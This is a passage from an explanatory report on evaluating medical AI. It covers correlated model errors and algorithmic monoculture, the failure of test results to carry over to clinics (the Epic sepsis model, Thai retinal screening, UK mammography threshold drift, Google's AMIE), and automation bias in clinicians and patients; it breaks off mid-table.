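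One failure, on the asthma case, persisted in every format. When the case contained only symptoms, the six models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 responses to the original prompt, 1 of 6 with the exam-style rules removed, none of 12 in free text after the message was rewritten, and 2 of 12 when they had to answer the rewritten message with a letter. The format therefore cannot fully explain this failure. But the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the patient needed the emergency department, and if that physician is right, most of the original study's 33 failures were reasonable advice. To settle the matter, more physicians would have to judge the asthma case, and the models would have to be tested on many other emergencies, because more versions of the asthma attack would provide no information about heart attacks. A model that missed none of 60 different emergencies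 would probably have a failure rate below 5%.

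## What changes when one model replaces many clinicians

The average clinician's error rate is an average over many people, who often err on different patients. If the doctor on one shift has never learned to recognise a rare drug reaction, the doctor on the next shift may have. A model with the same gap would miss the reaction on every shift, in every hospital that used it. Replacing many clinicians with one model can therefore concentrate errors on the same kinds of patients, even if it makes errors less common overall.

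### Errors that arrive together

Suppose each of n patients has a probability p of getting a wrong diagnosis, and r is the correlation between errors on any two of them. If r is 0, the errors are independent. If r is 1, either every patient gets a wrong diagnosis or nobody does. The expected number of errors is np in both cases, but the variance of the total, which measures how far it tends to stray from that average, is

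n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Each patient contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of patients adds r times as much. Because there are so many pairs, even a small correlation has a large effect. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients and an error rate of 5%.

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7 |
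| 0.01 | 50 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 69 |

A correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same month would arise, for example, if a model's error rate were 2.7% in nine months out of ten and 25.7% in the tenth, perhaps because of a new virus or a faulty software update. With 1,000 patients a month, that means about 27 errors in an ordinary month and 257 in a bad one. A one-month trial would have a 90% chance of falling in an ordinary month, when the error rate is only about half its long-run average of 5%.

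Clinicians' errors are correlated too, because each doctor sees many patients. Suppose 20 doctors see 50 patients each, with a correlation of 0.1 between errors by the same doctor and none between errors by different doctors. The standard deviation of the total number of errors is then about 17, compared with 69 for the model, because one doctor's bad month affects only 50 patients.

Under the expected-harm rule, this variation doesn't matter if harm is proportional to the number of errors. But harm may rise faster than the number of errors, because a hospital that could call back and treat 50 wrongly discharged patients in a month might be unable to do so for 257.

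### The loss of independent second opinions

Correlation also matters when two readers assess the same patient. Two independent readers who each miss 14% of sick patients will both miss about 2% (0.14 × 0.14), while two copies of one model that give the same answer to the same record will both miss 14%. In general, the share that both miss is

p² + r p(1 − p)

where r is now the correlation between the two readers' errors on the same patient. A correlation of 0.3 gives 5.6%. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital gains little if both hospitals rely on the same model.

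A different company's model may be only slightly more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Some of this agreement is probably harmless, such as when the answer key is wrong and two good models agree on the right answer.

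Shared errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Results in medicine are more encouraging. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that a combined list from five models had the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model's list. The combined list's first diagnosis was only as accurate as the best model's.

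### Thirty-four models and 200 radiology questions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, looked for errors that many medical question-answering systems share. They tested 34 language models from seven families, all of which a hospital could download and run itself. Eleven of the models were from one family, Qwen, so some overlap in their errors was likely.

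The test consisted of 200 multiple-choice questions that described radiology findings in words. The researchers took 104 from an earlier question set and 65 from examinations at the Technical University of Munich. A radiologist wrote the other 31 from published cases that had a clear diagnosis, enough detail to solve without the images and at least three plausible wrong answers. For all 200 questions, the radiologist also marked which answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Choosing one of these answers when it was incorrect counted as a high-risk error.

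Without reference material, the 34 models averaged 73.5% accuracy and made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions. All of them got the same two questions wrong. On one of these, about a child's neurological condition, 33 models chose a high-risk answer. If every question had been equally hard and the models' errors independent, the chance of all 34 failing on a given question would have been below one in a billion billion. More than half of the models made high-risk errors on each of the 15 worst questions. These questions made up 7.5% of the test but, by the published counts, accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors.

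Wind and colleagues did not compare the models with radiologists, who might have struggled with the same questions. The severity labels are also uncertain, because when a second radiologist judged which answers were high-risk, they agreed with the first on only 60% of the answers.

The researchers then gave the models different kinds of evidence. "Clean evidence" was an explanation, typically about 32 words, of why the right answer was right.

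| Material supplied | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| One search of the reference site Radiopaedia | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Clean evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% |

Clean evidence helped all 34 models, but the radiologist who wrote it knew the answers, and the explanations nearly revealed them. No hospital could supply such evidence for a patient whose diagnosis is still unknown. The two searches are closer to what a hospital could do, and they removed only a small share of the high-risk errors.

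Asking the same question repeatedly did not help much either. Eight of the models answered each question several times, usually 20, and taking each model's most common answer raised their average accuracy without reference material from 79.3% to 80.0%. Majority votes of three models did slightly worse on average than the best of the three. One panel of three large models was wrong on 14.5% of questions without reference material, and on about half of those, all three had chosen the same wrong answer. A doctor who took their agreement as confirmation would have been falsely reassured on those questions.

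### The theory of shared algorithms

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture", borrowed from the farming practice of planting a single crop, for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any of the people it replaces.

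Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own evaluator instead, it would get an independent ranking, which might put a better candidate first. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

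This result depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals can both give a patient the right diagnosis, so the theorem does not apply directly to medicine. Even in hiring, the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

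In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects. They divide the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. Two copies of a model that misses 14% of patients miss the same 14%, while independent failures would overlap for only 1.96%, so the ratio is about 7. In their experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

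Raghavan has since defended monoculture against some of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be out of work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this fails if each employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed threshold, because employers using different algorithms would then hire more people between them. Diagnosis resembles this exception, because a model can flag every patient above a threshold, and diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly. Independent readers can therefore find more disease between them, although they will also raise more false alarms.

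### Correcting a shared error

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes. For the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, changing what it predicted removed most of the bias. Retraining thousands of doctors would have been much harder.

Scale can also make a flaw easier to detect. Suppose a flaw adds 5 errors a month to the usual 50 at each of 100 hospitals. A single hospital would probably not notice, because its monthly total varies by about 7 by chance. Across all 100, the flaw adds 500 errors to the usual 5,000, while chance variation is only about 70 if the other errors are independent. Anyone who pooled the records would see the increase, provided the hospitals had found out the patients' true diagnoses. Finding these out may become harder if every doctor consults the same model, since fewer doctors will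 reach a different diagnosis that prompts someone to check.

Ordinary updates do not reliably fix shared errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) followed three commercial systems for each of three tasks from 2020 to 2022: recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. When one system improved, only 10% of the errors it fixed were on cases that both others also got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. In one update, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors that the other two shared but introduced 78 new ones. These developers may not have been trying to fix shared errors, so a targeted correction might do better.

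### Clinicians' shared blind spots

Clinicians learn from similar textbooks and follow the same guidelines, so their errors overlap too. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs made the same errors more often than expected by chance, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped more than the models' did. But the models' overlap was concentrated on dark skin. The share of images that both models got wrong was 8.2 percentage points higher than expected by chance on dark skin and 1.5 points lower on light skin. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. The study tested only two older models and two dermatologists, so it cannot establish whether models or dermatologists generally have more correlated errors.

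Doctors and models also find some of the same cases hard, and replacing the doctors with a model loses little or nothing on those cases. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), five AI systems all gave the wrong leading diagnosis in 8 of 150 primary-care cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who answered was also wrong. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a similar result for 40 rare conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed four, and most physicians, both senior and less experienced, missed the same four.

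The larger study by Zöller and colleagues found more differences between doctors and models. It covered 2,133 written cases, thousands of physicians and five models that are now well out of date. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model missed, and the combined answers of five physicians included it in 55% to 65%. The best model missed 34% of all cases and individual physicians missed 49%. The published figures imply that both missed about 24%, compared with 17% if their errors had been independent. Despite this correlation, a hospital that kept only the model would have lost many correct diagnoses, although a stronger model would leave fewer for physicians to add.

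### Measuring the overlap

To compare the two correlations, researchers would need at least two clinicians and two models to diagnose the same patients separately, and a reliable way to establish the correct diagnoses. They could then measure how often two clinicians misdiagnose the same patient, how often two models do, and how often a clinician and a model do. Running the same model twice on each patient would show how often its errors repeat.

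*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals make part of this comparison before adopting a model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, and the model would work from the same information without seeing theirs. Keeping the answers separate matters because, in 58 cases from a trial the paper cites, the model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

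In an invented example of 1,000 cases from Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. Independent errors would coincide in about 7 cases, so the overlap is roughly twice the chance level, and the correlation between the errors is about 0.1. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times the chance level, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could cause serious harm. They would also require the audit to be precise enough to rule out an overlap above the limit. At these error rates, a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits of 20,000. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a comparison from its own cases.

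Even a large audit of this kind would not show whether the model makes more errors in some months than in others. To find out, hospitals would need dated records of confirmed errors from many sites, covering the clinicians' work before the model was introduced and the model's work afterwards. Researchers could then compare how much the two error rates vary over time.

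## Whether test results carry over to the clinic

A test measures a model on the patients, records and equipment of particular places at a particular time. Another hospital may have healthier patients, less complete records or newer scanners, and may need a different threshold for action. Any of these can also change after the hospital adopts the model. A difference between the test data and the conditions of use is called distribution shift. Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately* describes a comparison in which algorithms were almost 10% less accurate at other sites.

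### Prevalence and false alarms

When prevalence falls, the share of a model's alarms that are false rises. That share is

F = (1 − π)(1 − c) / [(1 − π)(1 − c) + πs]

where π is the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The table assumes that s and c are both 90%.

| Prevalence | True alarms per 10,000 patients | False alarms per 10,000 patients | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
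| 20% | 1,800 | 800 | 31% |
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 84% |
| 0.2% | 18 | 998 | 98% |

A model tested on patients ill enough to be admitted, as in both *Science* studies, could move down this table when a hospital uses it in the waiting room. Its sensitivity would probably change too, because people who have only just sought help often have less advanced disease, which is harder to recognise.

Serious disease is rarer still in general practice, and there is very little evidence on AI triage there. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 22 studies. Nineteen used data from real patients in hospitals or emergency departments. The other three concerned primary care but relied on written cases or interviews, so none of the 22 tested a system on real patients in routine general practice.

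### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of test results not carrying over to the clinic is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

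In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model missed 67% of the stays with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged went on to have sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

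Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, from slightly worse than chance to as good as Epic had reported.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

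| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's new figures were confirmed, and the second version did better than the first at every site. But the right threshold varied greatly between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The table also shows that the model was most accurate at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alerts were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about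 half of the flagged patients would have had sepsis.

The AUROC also leaves out some of the sickest patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A model that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives advance warning in only about 42% of all cases.

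Staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, many of them false, for every patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### What clinicians chose to ask and order

The first version's poor results came partly from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used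 a definition closer to the official one and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

Any test on old records can overstate a model's ability in this way, because the records contain clues from the clinicians who wrote them. For example, a doctor who orders a blood culture already suspects an infection. Epic's first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings may have given doctors no new information. The Boston triage records likewise included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis, and a model that receives such a record benefits from the judgement of the person it might replace.

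The way cases are labelled can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as a miss. An alert could also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that this effect was small. They also repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version seems to add information.

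Old records can also make a model look worse than it is. If nobody asked whether a patient's chest pain spread to the arm, the model has to work without that information. If it flags a disease that nobody tested for, the researchers record a false alarm. They also record one if a doctor treats an infection early enough to prevent the sepsis that the model had correctly predicted. In Microsoft's simulation, a language model invented any results that the published case lacked. A model's own questions can get real answers only in a test with real patients.

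### Eye screening in Thailand

In Thailand, the main difficulty was getting usable images. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and the country had only 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away, and results could take ten weeks. Google had built a model that could produce a result in under ten minutes.

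*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reported that the model had a sensitivity of 96.8% on old images from Thailand, compared with 73.4% for the country's regional graders. But these figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 images, or 15%, because the human grader, the model or both had judged them too unclear to grade.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the model in 11 clinics. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images because nurses were working quickly and often in poor light. Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further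 delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

Rejecting a poor image is safer than guessing, but the patient may then miss the follow-up visit. Suppose a model rejects the images of a fifth of diseased patients and catches 91% of the rest. If half of those with rejected images miss the follow-up visit, and specialists find the disease in the other half, the programme catches about 83% of all diseased patients.

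For the images it could read, the model's accuracy largely carried over. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, where the model gave results on the spot and retina specialists checked every image. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, at almost the same specificity. The study excluded patients whose eyes the nurses could not photograph.

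Eye screening has since become one of the more established uses of diagnostic AI. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that Singapore uses a model nationally. It also cites an evaluation of 20,258 consecutive screening episodes in England, which found that software could replace the first human grader if people reviewed every positive result and a random tenth of the negatives.

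### Breast screening in Britain

Kelly and colleagues tested Google's mammography model on old images and then ran it silently on new ones. On the old images, the model had a higher sensitivity than the first human reader, 54.1% compared with 43.7%, counting cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. It flagged 6.5% of the women for recall, compared with the first reader's 5.5%. It also picked up a quarter of the interval cancers.

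The researchers then estimated that if the model replaced the second reader, it and the first reader would together flag 18% to 20% more cancers, and total reading time would fall by 32%. But this estimate did not include the final decision of the panel that settles disagreements. When Warren and colleagues had real readers do that step at two of the services, sensitivity rose only slightly.

In the silent phase, the model read new mammograms at 12 London sites in late 2023 and early 2024, without affecting anyone's care. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016. Within about two weeks, they saw that it was flagging far too many women.

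| | Model, original threshold | First reader, same period | Model, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The model could still tell cancers from healthy breasts, with an AUROC for individual breasts of 0.98 on both the old and the new images, counting only cancers found at screening. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but more women score above a fixed threshold.

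Kelly and colleagues attribute the doubling of the recall rate to a change in machine type. In the old images, the model had already flagged a larger share of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine than on an older one. If the scores follow a bell curve, raising them by only 0.3 standard deviations would produce that difference. The researchers also mention changes in the mix of patients and in the human readers, who had become less likely to recall healthy women. They did not measure how much each change contributed.

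They advise hospitals to introduce a model in stages, set the threshold on their own recent images and keep monitoring the results, rather than assume that one threshold will work everywhere. They expect new thresholds to correct moderate drift, meaning gradual change after a model is introduced, but think a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

Choosing a new threshold is difficult, however. The researchers wanted the model's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met this target, but at service 2 the gap was still 5.3 points. Raising the threshold also makes the model miss some cancers, and the researchers could not yet know how many, because interval cancers take years to appear. They had to use the recall rate instead, which varied considerably from week to week. A service with both old and new machines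 may need a threshold for each, since a single compromise threshold could make the model miss more cancers on the old machines and still raise too many alarms on the new ones.

### Language models with real patients

Most of the language models discussed so far have been tested on written cases or old records. Google's AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text, has had an early test in a working clinic. In earlier simulated consultations with actors, it matched primary care doctors and sometimes beat them. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Saab, Stutz and colleagues (2026) extended AMIE to plan treatment over several visits.

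Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tested AMIE at a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess. One hundred patients with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand, while a physician watched by video call. AMIE asked its own questions and suggested possible diagnoses, and the patient's doctor received the transcript. Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and determined each patient's final diagnosis.

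AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each case, and the list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses about equally and found no significant difference in the safety of the treatment plans. They judged the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

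This is encouraging, since AMIE could not examine the patients. But the comparison was not independent, because the doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis relied on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. If a doctor adopted AMIE's suggestion and the patient recovered, AMIE would count as correct even if it was wrong. Its accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in those confirmed by a test.

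The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat under the study's safety rules. By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The physicians did step in to clarify or correct something, such as when AMIE told a patient that a past operation was still in the future. The preprint reports three such occasions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later version in *The Lancet*, reports as many as six.

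The patients were also a selected group. The study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language or had only a phone to chat on. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about the emergencies that ChatGPT Health under-triaged.

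After 50 chats in the study, the researchers replaced the system's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two versions of the system. Hospitals will face the same problem whenever a supplier updates a model they have already tested.

Google also ran a larger randomised study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), in which participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a specially designed assistant or a basic chatbot. This design can show which of the two is better, but not whether either improves on ordinary care.

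### Tests that predicted results in use

The table compares earlier tests with later results for the models that have both.

| Model and measure | Earlier test | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1: AUROC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2: AUROC | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Google eye model: sensitivity | 96.8% | 91.4% |
| Google mammography model: AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
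| Google mammography model: recall rate | 6.5% | 11.3% and 12.3% |

The two eye studies defined disease differently, which may account for part of that fall. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but for these four, large tests on images from ordinary screening predicted fairly well how accurately a model would separate sick patients from healthy ones. The tests were much worse at predicting how many alarms a model would raise or how many images it would reject.

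A silent run at the hospital that plans to use the model is the best test of those practical matters. In London, it showed within two weeks that the threshold was wrong, without affecting any patients. A closer look at the old images might have revealed the same problem, because the 10.9% recall rate on the newer machine was much nearer to the later result than the overall rate of 6.5% was.

Tests on written cases have predicted real-world performance least well, at least for tools that the public uses directly. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the laboratory but less than 35% when people described the cases to them in conversation.

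A silent run cannot show whether patients end up healthier, because nobody acts on the model's advice. Showing that requires a trial like those in Sweden and Kenya. In the Kenyan trial, expert ratings were better, but there was no proven fall in treatment failures.

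## Whether clinicians and patients catch the model's errors

In the Kenyan and Swedish trials, clinicians made the final decisions. To catch the model's mistakes, a person must notice that an answer may be wrong, have information that did not come from the model, and have time to use it. If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all three would hold in only 51%. The person must also reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

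### The override sum

Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and r the share of its right answers that the person replaces with a wrong one. The final error rate is

E = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose a model is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction c of its wrong answers but rejects a fraction r of its right ones. The error rate after review is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r, where the first term is the model's errors left uncorrected and the second is correct advice wrongly rejected. Human review therefore lowers the error rate only if ec is greater than (1 − e)r. If the model is wrong in 14% of cases, the reviewer must be more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If it is wrong in 2%, the reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely.

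In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors had advice from an AI system when assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The published percentages imply that the AI was wrong in about 15% of decisions and that the doctors reached the right diagnosis in about a third of those. But in another 16% of decisions, the doctors disregarded correct advice and got the diagnosis wrong. Their final error rate was therefore about 26%, compared with 15% for the AI alone. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

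Rejecting a wrong answer is also easier than finding the right one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with advice from GPT-4. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step, it was right in 80% of cases. Radiologists who saw these explanations rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses and 6% to 9% of its right ones. If they had found the correct diagnosis every time they rejected a wrong one, they would have been right in at least 87% of cases. But every group of radiologists did worse than the model alone, so they found the correct diagnosis in at most about half of those cases. Their accuracy was still 12 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI.

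### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with a suggested rating for each. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

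| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time give readers some reason to become suspicious, and a more accurate model would give them less.

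Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice that one group received. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group that received flawed advice did significantly worse.

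How a model presents its advice also affects whether clinicians catch its errors. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed 25% to 31% of wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little explanation. When it listed five possible diagnoses, they followed the leading one in 63% to 80% of the cases where that diagnosis was wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of alternatives. The models in the Boston emergency study and Google's AMIE both produced lists of this kind.

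Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had planted these errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. For example, the light might well have been green for the neurological question that 33 of 34 models answered dangerously.

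Only some clinicians trust AI too much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported less trust in them. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. The dermatologists probably found wrong advice easier to recognise because they were working within their own specialty.

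### Physicians with a current model

The randomised part of the NOHARM study tested a much newer model. Wu and colleagues asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for six cases each, 606 plans in all. Each physician could use the internet and standard references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for another two, and anything, including commercial AI tools, for the remaining two.

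In the NOHARM study, physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but they still scored below many models working alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier trial, had found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning.

Some physicians never used the AI. Those who chatted with the study's assistant exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations it made. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians were therefore contributing useful actions that the model had missed.

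The benchmark may exaggerate the physicians' shortfall because it scores omissions strictly, even when a physician left out advice that seemed too obvious to write down. The results also provide more evidence about physicians ignoring good advice than about them catching harmful advice.

Omissions, the most common kind of severe error on this benchmark, are probably also the hardest to notice. A doctor can see a dangerous drug on the screen and object to it, but nothing on the screen shows that a test is missing. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one.

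Doctors may not use the time that AI saves to check its advice. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either a certified AI system or ordinary search tools. Physicians with AI averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the others, but were no more accurate. The share of correct first diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% with the search tools.

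### Members of the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has even less protection, because nobody with medical training reviews the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked them to imagine being ill. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they would normally use. Participants named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

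The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
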